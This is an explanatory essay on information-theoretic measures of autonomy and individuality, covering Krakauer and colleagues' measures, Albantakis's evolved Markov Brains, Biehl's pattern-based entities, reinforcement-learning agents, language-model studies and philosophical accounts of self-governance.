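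Leaving out every state that has never occurred would also be a mistake. A lifeguard who has never seen a swimmer in trouble may be ready to jump in, and that readiness is part of what she is like. Albantakis argues more generally for perturbing a system, because it may not pass through all its possible states by itself, and observing only the ones it does can hide how its mechanism works. The sensible compromise is to include the states that could arise in circumstances one cares about. But someone then has to choose those circumstances, and the measure loses the independence from particular environments that made equal weights attractive.

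Any of these interventions requires knowledge of how the system would respond in each state. Albantakis had this knowledge for her simulated agents because she could describe their small networks completely, and she found that observed and interventional values differed. She accepts that two systems with the same behaviour may differ widely in autonomy by the causal measures, because these depend on how a system produces its behaviour. For the clocks and the puppet, this is clearly an advantage. It is harder to see why one traffic light should be more autonomous than another because of what it would do if red and green were lit together.

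## When a system counts as an individual

Every value so far has depended on someone deciding where the system ends and its environment begins. That is easy for a clock but harder for a human body, which contains about 30 trillion human cells and 37 trillion microbes, according to figures Krakauer and colleagues quote. An ant colony is also hard to classify, because its members are physically separate and most workers never reproduce, yet the colony as a whole adapts to its surroundings. A virus needs the machinery of the cell it infects to complete its life cycle, but it evolves and keeps an identity distinct from that cell's.

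In their information theory of individuality, published in two versions in 2014 and 2020, Krakauer and colleagues use the predictive measures to look for the boundary between a system and its environment. They define an individual as an aggregate that carries information from its past into its future. They imagine visitors to another planet who want to find its living individuals without knowing what kind of life to expect. Looking for cell membranes might not help, because membranes may be only one way for a living thing to hold together. The visitors would instead record many quantities over time, divide them into a possible system and its environment, and keep the divisions in which the system carries close to the maximum amount of information forward.

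### Three forms of individual

The 2020 version distinguishes three forms of individuality, each with its own measure. The last column of the table lists the one-bit systems for which that measure is 1 bit.

| Form | Measure | Biological or physical example | One-bit systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organismal | A* | Complex organisms adapted to their surroundings | Memory bit, clocks |
| Colonial | A | Microbes | Memory bit, toggle |
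| Environmentally determined | J | Vortices produced by temperature gradients in a fluid | Copier, toggle |

An organism in this sense shares a lot of information with its surroundings and holds more that is private to it. Microbes share little, so they have to keep regulating themselves through interaction with their surroundings. A vortex gets its structure mostly from outside.

The 2014 version assigned a high A to organisms and a high A* − A to colonies. Krakauer and colleagues expected that difference to be large when an individual and its environment have complex synergistic relationships. But synergistic information lowers the difference, as the toggle's −1 shows, so such a colony would score low. The 2020 version corrects this by using A for colonies. It also treats a high J as a third way of being an individual, whereas the 2014 version took it as a sign that the researcher had picked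 the wrong unit of analysis.

The earlier reading of J seems better. The copier has the highest possible J for a one-bit system, but it is hard to see what makes it an individual. J doesn't suit the vortex either. A steady temperature gradient has no entropy, so it can't add information about the vortex's next state. J is therefore 0, even though the vortex would disappear without the gradient. Krakauer and colleagues also say that a system with minimal J is neither organismal nor colonial, but the memory bit has a J of 0 and scores 1 bit on both of the other measures.

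### What the two-variable model showed

Krakauer and colleagues explored these forms in their two-unit model by varying how strongly the system depends on its own state (α), on the environment (β) and on the two in combination (γ). The following values, calculated from their formula, show the main patterns. Strengths not listed are zero.

| Strengths | Environment | A* | A | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
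| α = 2 | Fair coin | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| α = 2, γ = 5 | Fair coin | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| α = 8, γ = 5 | Fair coin | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| β = 5 | Fair coin | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| β = 5 | Repeats itself 98% of the time | 0.87 | 0 | 0.13 |

In the first row, the organismal and colonial measures agree because all the information is unique to the system. Raising γ to 5 brings the system close to the toggle. Organismal individuality then disappears, while the colonial measure stays high and becomes almost indistinguishable from environmental determination. The third row shows the exception that Krakauer and colleagues noted, where organismal individuality remains at high γ if α is also high.

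They also report that, with γ at zero, both forms of individuality are easiest to detect when α and β are high. However, α also has to be clearly larger than β. If both are very large and equal, the system keeps its state when the environment's state matches it, and otherwise its next state is random. The diner who either repeats his last order or copies the strangers follows the same rule, and his A* and A are only 0.19 and 0.31 bits.

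In the last two rows, the system only copies its environment. When the environment changes from a coin to something that usually repeats itself, A* rises from 0 to 0.87 bits. Krakauer and colleagues interpret this as the system adapting to its environment and internalizing information that used to flow in. But the system follows the same rule in both rows. A* is also 0.87 bits in the first row, where the system remembers its own state and ignores the environment. A* therefore counts the environment's regularity as the system's own, as it did for the thermometer in the cellar.

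### Degrees and levels

Krakauer and colleagues allow individuality to vary by degree, whereas most definitions in biology make it all or nothing. They also allow it to occur at any level of organization and to be nested, so organelles can be individuals within cells that are also individuals. They point out that cells, such as blood cells and neurons, differ in how independently they act. Aggregates with low autonomy might be "pre-individuals" that later develop the ability to replicate.

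They also suggest that a new level of organization forms when the parts of a system come to rely on the same slowly changing quantities. Each slower quantity averages over the noisy activity of the faster ones, so it predicts the near future better. For example, proteins last longer than the RNA from which cells make them, and cells last longer than their proteins.

A colony could reasonably count as an individual to some degree, but the measures don't provide a scale for comparing it with an ant. A colony has far more possible states than one of its ants, so it can easily carry more bits forward even if it is much more loosely organized. As with the pendulum, a finer description also raises the number of bits. Dividing A* by the entropy of the next state would remove some of this effect, but then a memory bit would get the highest possible score.

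### Moving the boundary

Krakauer and colleagues proposed finding an individual's boundary by starting with a small system and moving variables into it from the environment. If autonomy rises and J falls, the researcher has reason to think the larger system captures more of the individual. If autonomy doesn't rise, the added variable belongs outside. For example, someone who has recorded only an animal's movements should predict the animal much better after adding its metabolism, but adding a second animal's limbs is unlikely to improve the prediction.

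Let D be the part that moves into the system and R the rest of the environment. Krakauer and colleagues derive the new values from the chain rule:

- new A* = A* + I(D';S|S') + I(S',D';D|S)
- new A = A + I(S',D';D|R) + I(D';S|R,D,S')
- new J = J − I(S';D|S) + I(D';R|S,D,S')

Conditional mutual information is never negative. The first two lines only add such terms, so A* and A can never fall. The larger system includes more variables to predict and more variables to predict them with, and neither addition removes existing information. A system therefore always scores at least as high as any system nested inside it, and the system that includes everything has the highest score.

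J can rise or fall when a part is added to a system. The second term in its formula is an influence on the old system that is now internal, and the third is an influence on the added part that still comes from outside. Adding the coin to the copier that copies it lowers J from 1 bit to 0. Adding a copier to a memory bit, without the coin, raises J from 0 to 1 bit. A fall in J is therefore informative, but J is also 0 for the system that includes everything and for any collection of parts that their surroundings don't affect.

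The test fails badly on two unrelated memory bits. Each has an A* and an A of 1 bit. Together they have four equally likely states, each of which leads to itself, so the pair scores 2 bits on both measures, and J is still 0. Autonomy has risen, so by the 2014 rule both bits belong to the same individual. A hundred such bits, however far apart, would be one individual with 100 bits. Adding any unrelated thing raises the score unless that thing is random or never varies. The test therefore separates what is predictable from what isn't, but it doesn't separate individuals from each other.

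This problem is hard to see in the example of the second animal's limbs, because the researcher there still predicts only the first animal. In the formulas, the limbs must also be predicted, and A* rises because their current position predicts their next one well. A researcher could instead keep the original target and count only the extra information about it, I(S';D|S). That rule would leave the unrelated bit outside the system, but it would also make the wind part of a weathervane, because the wind adds a lot of information about where the weathervane will point.

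Krakauer and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that A* and A are not enough to find precise boundaries, which would also require a penalty on the size of the system. They did not propose a particular penalty. The simplest would be a fixed amount for each variable, but that doesn't help with the memory bits. If the amount is below 1 bit, adding another memory bit is always a net gain, so the system would include all of them, and if it is above 1 bit, the system would include none. A penalty per variable that increases with the system's size would limit how many bits are included, but it would group them arbitrarily.

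### Comparing the whole with its parts

What the unrelated bits lack is any connection between them, and a researcher can look for one by subtracting what the parts predict separately from what they predict together. For a system with two parts, the excess is

I(S₁',S₂';S₁,S₂) − I(S₁';S₁) − I(S₂';S₂).

In another pair, the first bit is a memory bit and the second flips whenever the first is 1. Each joint state determines the next, so if both bits start at random, the pair again scores 2 bits. But the second bit's current state alone doesn't help predict its next state.

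| Pair | Whole | Sum of the parts | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated memory bits | 2 | 1 + 1 | 0 |
| A memory bit that toggles another bit | 2 | 1 + 0 | 1 |
| Two clocks in step | 1 | 1 + 1 | −1 |

The first two results are what one would hope for, but the second depends on looking only one step back. An observer who knows the toggled bit's last two states can tell whether it is flipping and predict its next state from its own past, so the excess falls to 0.

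Shared information creates another difficulty. Both clocks carry the same bit, which the sum includes twice and the whole only once, so the excess is −1 whether the clocks run separately or drive each other. Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genome. In a comparison of many bodies, the sum would include that information trillions of times and the whole only once, so the excess could be enormously negative for something that is clearly an individual.

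Intervention helps here, as it did with a single system. If someone sets the two clocks independently and at random, the whole scores 2 bits whether each clock reverses its own bit or the other's. If each reverses its own, the parts also score 2 bits in total, so the excess is 0. If each reverses the other's, neither clock's state predicts its own next state, so the parts score 0 and the excess is 2 bits. Balduzzi's *Detecting emergent processes in cellular automata with excess information* (2011) similarly compares the effective information of a system with that of its subsystems. In the Game of Life, this "excess information" distinguishes gliders, whose cells process information synergistically, from blank patches of the grid, where the processing is redundant.

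Subtracting the scores of all the parts at once can still make a group look more unified than it is. If an unrelated memory bit joins the toggling pair, the three together score 3 bits and the parts score 1, 0 and 1, so the excess is 1 bit. All of that excess comes from the pair. Splitting the group into the pair and the memory bit leaves an excess of 3 − 2 − 1 = 0 bits.

Integrated information theory, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's theory of consciousness, deals with this by considering every way of dividing a system and using the one that makes the least difference. The group of three therefore has no integrated information, but the pair has some under this simple calculation. More recent versions also cut influences in one direction at a time. The toggled bit has no effect on the memory bit, so cutting that direction loses nothing, and the pair no longer qualifies as an individual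 either. Whether it should count as one depends on what the concept is for. Few people would call a puppeteer and a puppet one individual, even though they are closely connected.

One can use integration as a criterion of unity without accepting that it is related to consciousness. Integration measures something different from A* and A. For example, the memory bit is highly self-predicting but has no parts to integrate, and a well-integrated system can still depend heavily on its environment.

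### Individuals that move or rebuild themselves

These comparisons all assume that a system consists of the same variables from one moment to the next. But many individuals consist of different variables at different times, including gliders in the Game of Life and Varela's model of autopoiesis, which Ay and colleagues used as test cases for conditional autonomy.

The Game of Life runs on a grid of cells that are either live or dead. A dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its eight neighbours are live, and a live cell survives if two or three of them are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells. After four steps it has the same shape but has moved one cell diagonally. Only one of the five cells that were live at the start is live after those four steps, and none are live after eight.

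Suppose a researcher defines the system as a fixed block of cells that is empty until a glider arrives. Nothing in the block helps predict the arrival, so for those few steps J is high and the block has almost no autonomy. If the researcher follows the pattern as it moves, each of its four phases leads to the next. With a random starting phase and an otherwise empty grid, A* and A are both 2 bits, the same as for the pendulum. The glider is therefore autonomous only if the system is defined to move with it, so the researcher has to recognize the glider before measuring it.

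The theory of autopoiesis ranks such patterns differently. According to *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020), the computer scientist Randall Beer examined the glider and two simpler patterns, the block and the blinker, and found that all three satisfy Maturana and Varela's conditions of closure and of having a boundary. The block is a square of four live cells that keep one another alive and never change, so its A* is 0 if it is always in the same place. The blinker alternates between a horizontal and a vertical row of three cells, so its A* is 1 bit. The block, blinker and glider are equally autopoietic, but self-prediction gives them 0, 1 and 2 bits respectively, which reflects the length of their cycles rather than how well they hold together.

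*Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency* (2025), a preprint, returns to the Game of Life and uses separate information measures for self-determination and under-determination. These measures correspond roughly to the two notions behind A.

Varela's model, also called the tessellation automaton, imitates a cell. A catalyst turns pairs of substrate particles into links, and the links bond into a chain that can close around the catalyst as a membrane. When a link falls apart, a new one made inside the membrane can fill the gap. *Simulated Autopoiesis in Liquid Automata* (2024), which reproduces the model, also describes a rule that bonds can form only obtuse angles. *Self-Reference, Biologic and the Structure of Reproduction* (2015) compares this "proto-cell" with the glider because both arise naturally rather than by design.

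The proto-cell stays in roughly one place, but its material changes. If the system is a particular set of links, it ceases to exist when they decay, even though the membrane is still there. If the system is whatever links currently make up the membrane, A* can be lower for a membrane that repairs itself than for a dead one. Suppose a membrane has eight links, and at each step a random link breaks and the previous break heals. The position of the current gap doesn't help predict the next one, so A* is 0. Now suppose a dead ring of eight links is permanently missing one, which is equally likely to be any of them. The gap stays where it is, so A* is 3 bits.

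By this measure, the ring that never heals is more autonomous than the membrane that repairs itself, which is the opposite of what Maturana and Varela meant by autonomy. This also conflicts with Krakauer and colleagues' own requirement that the machinery behind an individual should correct errors, because correcting an error erases information about it. A coarser description that records only whether there is a closed membrane gives a better result. If half of all runs start without one and never form one, the present state predicts the next perfectly and A* is 1 bit. The membrane's organization is then what persists, but the researcher has to know in advance to record it.

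### Patterns instead of variables

Biehl concludes from cases like the glider that an individual should not be defined as a set of variables. He requires a definition to allow entities to extend across space and time, occupy different cells at different times, and differ between possible histories. The last requirement is the hardest to satisfy. A researcher could follow one particular glider by specifying in advance which cells make up the system at each moment. But in another history that glider might start elsewhere or not exist, and the same list of cells would then contain no glider.

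The same point applies to animals. In *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*, Biehl, Ikegami and Polani imagine a model of the whole biosphere. They argue that any representation of agents in it has to allow for organisms that replace their material through metabolism, change location through motility, and are different or absent in some histories.

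Biehl therefore defines entities as patterns, meaning particular cells with particular values at particular times. A pattern is an entity if every part of it makes every other part more probable. To check this, one divides the pattern into parts and calculates

log₂(probability of the whole pattern / product of the probabilities of its parts).

The pattern qualifies if the result is positive for every possible division. Biehl calls the smallest of these results complete local integration. The procedure of searching through all divisions comes from integrated information theory.

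He worked out the entities of two very small systems, one of which is the pair of unrelated memory bits followed for three time steps. The pattern in which the first bit is 0 all three times has probability 1/2. Separating the first time from the other two gives parts with probabilities of 1/2 each, whose product is 1/4, so the result is 1 bit. No other division gives less, so the pattern is an entity. A pattern that includes both bits is not an entity, because dividing it between the bits gives a result of 0. The definition therefore treats the unrelated bits as separate without a penalty for size.

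It also allows some strange entities. The bit's values at the first and third times form an entity without the value in between, because each makes the other more probable. This entity overlaps with the one that includes all three times. Biehl found that his entities generally overlap in this way, so two different entities can share a past and then both continue. He compares this to two aligned beams of light on a wall that then separate. Because of this overlap, his definition of perception doesn't give a unique answer about what an entity perceives.

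Two clocks that keep the same time would count as one entity even if each had its own spring, because the time on one makes the same time on the other more probable. The calculation uses probabilities without intervention, so it can't distinguish clocks that are connected from clocks that started in step. Biehl also accepts that not every entity is an agent, since the parts of a soap bubble support each other too.

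The definition is attractive mainly because it could settle questions of identity over time. Several methods can pick out the patterns before and after two gliders collide, but they don't determine whether one of the gliders survived. Integrated information theory has the same gap when it is applied to a system one moment at a time. If gliders turn out to be entities in Biehl's sense, the definition would show which ones last through a collision. He did not establish that they are, and he says the calculation is infeasible for large systems without significant approximations.

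### A whole with its own dynamics

A flock of starlings seems to move as one thing. Two measures associated with Anil Seth are meant to capture this by comparing a large-scale variable, such as the flock's average position, with the variables for the parts.

Seth's Granger emergence, which he tested on simulated flocking, is positive when the parts' pasts help predict a large-scale variable and the variable's own past improves the forecast further. He calculates it by multiplying the variable's Granger autonomy relative to the parts by the average Granger causality from the parts to the variable. But a flock's average position can be calculated from the positions of the birds, so the birds' full history already contains all the information in the average's past. If the forecast uses that full history with a good enough method, the average's past adds nothing and Granger emergence is 0. A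 positive value shows that the forecast from the parts failed to use some of this information, perhaps because it was linear or didn't go back far enough.

In *Dynamical independence*, Barnett and Seth (2021) assume that a large-scale variable carries no information about its future beyond what the parts and the environment provide. They then reverse the comparison and measure how much the parts add to a prediction from the variable's own past. This is the information flow J, with the parts in place of the environment. If J is 0, the variable is dynamically independent of its parts.

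In a galaxy, for example, the average position and total momentum of the stars predict their own future values perfectly, and knowing where each star is doesn't improve the prediction. Most other summaries of the stars would not have this property.

The values can be calculated exactly in a smaller case. A man has two pockets. Each starts with a coin in it half the time, and every day he swaps their contents with probability 1/2. Each pocket's contents today give 0.19 bits about its contents tomorrow, and the other pocket's contents add 0.31 bits, so neither pocket is dynamically independent. The total number of coins never changes, so today's total completely predicts tomorrow's. The total has an A* of 1.5 bits, and it is dynamically independent because knowing what is in each pocket adds nothing to the prediction.

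Dynamical independence can also hold at several levels at once. If one variable is independent of the parts, and a coarser variable is independent of the first, the coarser variable is independent of the parts too. This supports nesting better than A* does, because a higher level doesn't qualify simply by being larger.

But a variable can be dynamically independent without its past helping to predict its future. For example, when two coins are tossed repeatedly, whether they match is dynamically independent of the individual coins, because neither the last results nor whether they matched helps predict the next match. Barnett and Seth accept this. A researcher looking for a persistent individual would therefore also have to require a high A*.

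Even that would not exclude the unrelated memory bits. Whether they match never changes, so it can be predicted perfectly from its own past, and knowing the value of each bit doesn't improve the prediction. Dynamical independence identifies the level at which a system can be described by itself, but it doesn't show that the parts belong together. Barnett and Seth take the boundary between the system and its environment as given, and refer readers to Krakauer and colleagues for an approach to finding it.

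## What the measures found in evolved and trained agents

The boundary between system and environment is easier to draw for simulated agents, because the program specifies which units belong to the agent and what inputs they receive from outside. A researcher can also put a simulated agent into every possible state. Albantakis used both advantages to compare more than a dozen measures related to autonomy on the same set of agents.

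Her agents were Markov Brains, small networks of units that are either on or off. Each had up to five sensors, three motor units and at most four hidden units, which are neither sensors nor motors. Every unit followed a fixed, deterministic logical rule. The wiring and rules evolved over 50,000 to 150,000 generations, as the simulation copied the more successful networks with mutations.

Agents had to follow a winding path on which signs marked the turns. They gained points for each location they reached on the path and lost a fraction of a point for each step off it. In the first condition, the two signs had fixed meanings. In the second, the simulation reassigned their meanings at random before each trial. In the third, it did the same with four signs.

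Albantakis ran the evolution 50 times in each condition and took one agent from the last generation of each run. All 50 agents with fixed signs completed every path, as did 31 of the 50 with two changing signs and 16 of the 50 with four. She analysed these 97 agents, which also completed two paths they had not evolved on. Agents with changing signs used 3.4 hidden units on average, compared with 1.9 for those with fixed signs.

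| Measure | Differences between conditions | Differences between agents in the same condition |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional autonomy, A | Near 0 with fixed signs, about 1 bit with changing signs | Very small |
| Interventional version, Â | Lower with fixed signs | Large |
| Self-prediction, A* | Different averages in all three conditions | Highest values in agents with loops between hidden units |
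| Share of actions caused by hidden units | Small compared with the differences between agents | Large |

### Why one measure follows the task and another follows the wiring

An agent that remembers what the signs mean must keep 1 bit of information that may be missing from its last four sensor readings, however its network stores that bit. Agents on the same task therefore had almost the same A. Four signs might have required more memory than two, but every successful agent in the four-sign condition ignored at least one of the two sensors that encoded the signs. Two of the 16 ignored both, so they must have completed the paths without using the signs.

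The interventional version, Â, depends on how the network stores the bit. Suppose one agent keeps the meaning of the signs in a single hidden unit, and another keeps a copy in each of two units, so the two always agree. A is 1 bit for both agents. To compute Â, Albantakis set all possible states equally often, which would make the second agent's units disagree half the time. Each unit would still keep the value it was given, so Â would be 2 bits for this agent and 1 bit for the first.

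Across all 97 agents, the correlation between A and Â was 0.70. Albantakis attributes the higher interventional values partly to the greater variety of states she set, and partly to causal influences that don't show up as correlations in normal activity. The example of the two units is a reason for some caution about the second explanation, because the extra bit in that example comes entirely from states in which the copies disagree, and these never occur in normal operation.

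Self-prediction had a correlation of 0.99 with the network's entropy, largely because the network has no randomness. Its present state completely determines the next state of its hidden and motor units, so only the next sensor readings are uncertain. An agent that passes through more states therefore has a higher A*, much as a pendulum has a higher A* when it is described more finely.

Another pair of measures gave different results for recorded and perturbed activity. Albantakis estimated how complex each agent's activity was by how hard it was to compress. While the agents performed the task, complexity was lowest in the condition with two changing signs. When she put the networks into every possible state and held their sensors fixed, the order of the conditions reversed. She concludes that the environment accounts for almost all the complexity of agents with fixed signs, while the other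 agents are capable of more complex activity than they show during the task.

### Self-determination, closure and agency

Albantakis divides the measures into three categories. Self-determination is how far a system determines its own internal states, and A, A* and their interventional versions measure it. Closure is whether the system forms an entity separate from its environment, and its measures are information flow, non-trivial closure and integrated information. Agency is how far the system's internal mechanisms, rather than external influences, determine its actions.

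Her measure of agency is the share of an agent's actions that its hidden units cause. For each action, she finds the direct causes one step earlier and divides the credit between hidden units and sensors using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages over every order in which the contributors could receive credit. If a motor unit combines a hidden unit and a sensor the way the toggle combines its two bits, each gets half the credit. Averaging avoids having to put either the system or the environment first, but it doesn't show that an equal split is right.

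This share did not correlate with any of the other proposed measures of autonomy. Two tiny networks show why. In the first, a hidden unit copies a sensor and a motor unit copies the hidden unit. The hidden unit directly causes every action, so its share is 100%. But A is 0, because the last two sensor readings fully predict both units. In the second, a motor unit copies a sensor while a hidden unit switches on and off by itself, starting from a random state. A is 1 bit, but the hidden unit's share is 0.

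In one evolved agent with fixed signs, the hidden units caused a large share of the actions, even though Â was low and integrated information was 0. In another, they caused a small share, but Â was intermediate. An agent with two changing signs scored highly on all three measures. A ranking of agents by "autonomy" would therefore depend on which measure mattered most, and averaging the scores would hide the difference between an agent that relays its input and one whose inner activity never affects what it does.

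Among the measures of closure, neither information flow nor non-trivial closure clearly correlated with integrated information, which is 0 by definition in networks without loops between units. All three conditions produced successful agents both with and without such loops, so the task did not require them.

### What four hidden units can establish

Some of the conclusions hold even though these agents are small, because they need only a single example. If two agents complete the same paths but differ widely in Â, then performance doesn't determine Â, and results from larger networks can't overturn that. Similarly, one agent is enough to show that an agent can score highly on one category and low on another.

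The correlations are much less likely to generalize. The link between A* and entropy would weaken in a noisy system, since tosses of a fair coin have 1 bit of entropy and an A* of 0. The correlation of 0.85 between A and A* must come mostly from differences between the conditions, because A hardly varies within any of them. Correlations across a different mixture of tasks could be quite different.

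Determinism also left the noise term in conditional autonomy (A) untested, because without noise A equals non-heteronomy. Subtracting noise is meant to separate agents that direct themselves from agents that behave randomly, and the study could not show whether A does this.

The selection of agents also matters, because all 53 agents that Albantakis left out had evolved with changing signs. Some of them may also have carried the missing bit but failed for other reasons, or they may have lacked it. Without their A values, it is hard to say whether A tracks the demands of a task or success at meeting them. A task with more to remember, and more than one useful thing to remember, might also reveal differences between agents that cannot appear when there is only one bit to remember.

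### Agents that learn from rewards

Albantakis's networks changed only between generations, whereas Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022) studied agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. In *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent’s Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, they measured A, A* and non-trivial closure in these agents. They paused training at intervals, calculated how often each combination of states occurred, and divided the information about the agent's next state into unique, shared and synergistic parts. Their main results use BROJA, and the shared-exclusions measure gave qualitatively similar results.

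In the first experiment, an agent moved around a five-by-five grid and collected food that appeared in the corners. It gained 10 points for each piece of food and lost 1 for each move. At every step, uncollected food had either a 4% or a 10% chance of disappearing. At 4%, the best strategy was always to go after the food, while at 10% it was better to ignore food that was too far away. The environment's state was the location of the food, if there was any, and the agent's state was the corner or corners it was heading for.

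Shared information rose during training as the agent's destinations came to match the food's location. At the lower probability, the agent's unique information ended at 0, so A* consisted entirely of shared information. Ingel and colleagues expected this, because the best possible strategy is to always follow the food, and the agent's destination can then be predicted from the food's location.

How autonomy changed during training is less clear. Ingel and colleagues describe a decrease in the autonomy measures when they report the grid results, and attribute it to optimal behaviour being more restrictive. But their later discussion describes an upward trend for most of training and a fall at the end. The early values also depended heavily on whether the agent and the food started in fixed or random states. This experiment doesn't support a general claim that learning makes agents either more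 or less autonomous.

A further problem is that the agent's state depends on the environment's state by definition, so some of the shared information between them is unsurprising. Ingel and colleagues first used the agent's location as its state, but found the results hard to interpret. They then used its destination, which they worked out from its location, its strategy and the location of the food.

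### Remembering a pattern

The second experiment used a neural network with memory. The agent had to reproduce the repeating pattern 2, 1, 1, which was sometimes visible and sometimes hidden for a whole round. Ingel and colleagues trained 30 agents at each of 11 hiding probabilities, ranging from 0 to 1. An agent that always chose 1 would be right two times in three, so doing better required copying the visible symbols or remembering the pattern.

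The correlation between shared information and success during training was 0.92 when the pattern was hidden 90% of the time. It was −0.07 when the pattern was hidden 10% of the time, presumably because an agent could do well by copying what it saw. This is good evidence that shared information can reflect whether an agent has learned a regularity it needs.

At the end of training, A also made up a larger proportion of the total information when the pattern was hidden more often, although its value in bits fell. Ingel and colleagues interpret the larger proportion as greater autonomy, because these agents had to internalize the pattern. But a perfect memory of the pattern would not raise A in their calculation. Suppose an agent stores only the current position in the pattern. This has three equally likely values, so its entropy is 1.58 bits. The environment's state includes the same position,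 even when the agent can't see it, so all 1.58 bits are shared and A is 0.

The answer changes if the environment includes only what the agent sees, as in Albantakis's study. On a hidden step, the agent sees a blank, which gives no information about the position, so its memory contributes all 1.58 bits to A. The same successful memory could therefore get opposite values in the two studies, and the A that Ingel and colleagues measured must come from something else the network stored or from errors in the estimates.

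Estimation errors could be substantial. Ingel and colleagues sorted the memory's values into 15 bins and recorded 600 steps at each pause in training. With six environment states, there are 15 × 15 × 6 = 1,350 possible combinations of present state, next state and environment, more than twice the number of recorded steps. Many combinations may never occur, but estimates from raw frequencies tend to be too high when data are this sparse.

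Ingel and colleagues also tested whether unique information predicts how well agents cope with misleading observations. They replaced a visible symbol with the wrong one 20% of the time, expecting agents that relied on memory to do better. The correlation between unique information and success was 0.36 when the pattern was usually hidden, but slightly negative at most other settings. Even the highest correlation accounts for only about 13% of the variation in success. When they changed the pattern to 2, 2, 2, most agents copied it correctly while it was visible and returned to 2, 1, 1 when it was hidden. The agents evidently used both memory and observation, but their unique information had no interesting relationship with success in this test.

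### Larger agents and language models

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published values of A or A* as measures of autonomy for a large trained agent or a single language-model agent. Albantakis could list every state of her networks, but this is impractical for a language model because its response may depend on thousands of words of preceding text, and almost no text of that length occurs twice. Researchers have instead measured related quantities, mostly for other purposes.

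One measure describes how closely an agent's observations, actions and outcomes are linked. In *The Informational Cost of Agency*, Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026) calculate how much information the observation and action together give about the outcome, then divide it by the sum of the entropies of all three. The result can't exceed 0.5. They found an average of 0.33 for 21 agents trained to control a simulated running robot, and cite 0.275 for conversations with language models and about 0.48 for a double pendulum, which takes no actions. They interpret the lower values as a consequence of being able to respond to the environment.

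A simple reflex also lowers the score. If an agent's action copies a random bit it observes, and the outcome copies the action, the three entropies add up to 3 bits and the information about the outcome is 1 bit, which gives 0.33. Noise lowers the score too. A memory bit that keeps its state 94% of the time gets 0.34 without taking any actions. The measure may be useful for its intended purpose of noticing that a robot's behaviour has changed, but a score of one third doesn't distinguish an agent from a reflex or a noisy memory bit.

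*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues, 2026) adds a condition of choice, which requires that an agent's state leave some uncertainty about its action. Albantakis's 97 agents have deterministic networks, so none of them would meet this condition if the state included all their sensors and hidden units.

Two other studies concern what agents do to their surroundings. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates how much information an agent's actions can transmit to its later observations. *From Prediction to Self* (2026) compares a small network's predictions with and without information about its own action. Including the action improved prediction even when the actions were random, so the improvement alone doesn't show that the network directs itself.

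*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) measures something closer to self-prediction, but for groups. Ten language-model agents each proposed a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten add 5 after hearing "too low", the total jumps by 50 and may overshoot, so they do better if they respond differently from one another. Riedl measured how well the group's error predicted its next error, then subtracted what each agent's guess predicted on its own.

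The typical result was above zero after corrections for bias and for trends over time. Only about 3.5% of the 600 groups individually passed a test that 5% should pass by chance, although the evidence from all groups combined was very strong. When Riedl gave the agents personas and told them to consider what the others might do, the guesses of three agents together also helped predict the group's next error, but the success rate did not change significantly. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) uses the experiment as an example of how to test whether a group is more than the sum of its parts. The experiment doesn't measure how autonomous any of the ten agents is.

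Information flow is the closest measure for individual speakers. In *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026) use one language model to predict a speaker's next words with and without access to what the other speaker said. The difference between the two predictions estimates J. The conversations they analysed included 3,000 written by GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, for pairs of speakers with rigid or flexible styles of thinking.

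Information flow depended on the style of the source, averaging 0.52 from flexible speakers and 0.46 from rigid ones. The recipient's style made no significant difference, even though rigid people are supposed to be harder to influence. Someone who rejects every argument still has to mention the arguments, which makes the replies partly predictable. J therefore doesn't measure open-mindedness, at least in these artificial conversations. Goodall and colleagues present the experiment only as a test of whether their measure responds to a difference in style.

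*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) examines influence more directly by changing a language model's conversation partner. It compares how the model writes when talking to a different model with how it writes when talking to a copy of itself. For example, Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, strongly affected its partners' use of boldface and how they ended conversations. The paper measures features of the text instead of bits, but replacing the partner is an intervention, so it gives better evidence of influence than prediction from a fixed transcript.

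Goodall and colleagues' method could also estimate conditional autonomy if it withheld the speaker's own earlier words from the model instead of the partner's. As with the delay line, the result would depend on how much history the calculation included, because a speaker's earlier words may repeat what the partner said before.

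## Predictive independence and self-governance

An evolved network that remembers what a sign means can have 1 bit of conditional autonomy. Treating that bit as a degree of self-governance, which is what philosophers mean by autonomy, requires an argument like this:

1. An agent governs itself to the extent that its conduct comes from itself.
2. Its conduct comes from itself to the extent that its own state improves a prediction already based on the environment.
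3. Conditional autonomy, A, therefore measures how far the agent governs itself.

Both premises resemble views held by people who study agents. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, describe a common view that agency is a kind of self-control that lets organisms act freely and independently of their surroundings. Shirt-Ediss (2016), in *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells*, observes that people trying to measure autonomy tend to equate it with self-determination, and self-determination with statistical independence from the environment, citing Granger autonomy and conditional autonomy as examples.

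Some philosophy also supports the second premise. On Michael Bratman's account, an agent's plans connect her earlier and later selves, and she governs herself when her conduct fits those plans. If a woman decides in January to run every morning in March, her state in January predicts what she does in March, whatever the weather. Such a planner should have a high A.

### Motives that come from within

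Immanuel Kant would have rejected the first premise if "from itself" means "from inside the person". In *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he calls a will autonomous when it acts on a law that it gives itself through reason, and heteronomous when it acts to get something it happens to desire. Inclinations are part of a person's nature, but reason did not produce them, so Kant counts acting on them as heteronomy. His example is a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because it is good for business.

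Suppose two shopkeepers return every lost wallet, one on principle and the other because she loves being thanked. If half of all shopkeepers would keep the wallets, and nobody yet knows what these two are like, each has an A of 1 bit, but Kant would call only the first autonomous. Knowing their motives wouldn't make their scores differ, because both motives predict returning the wallets equally well.

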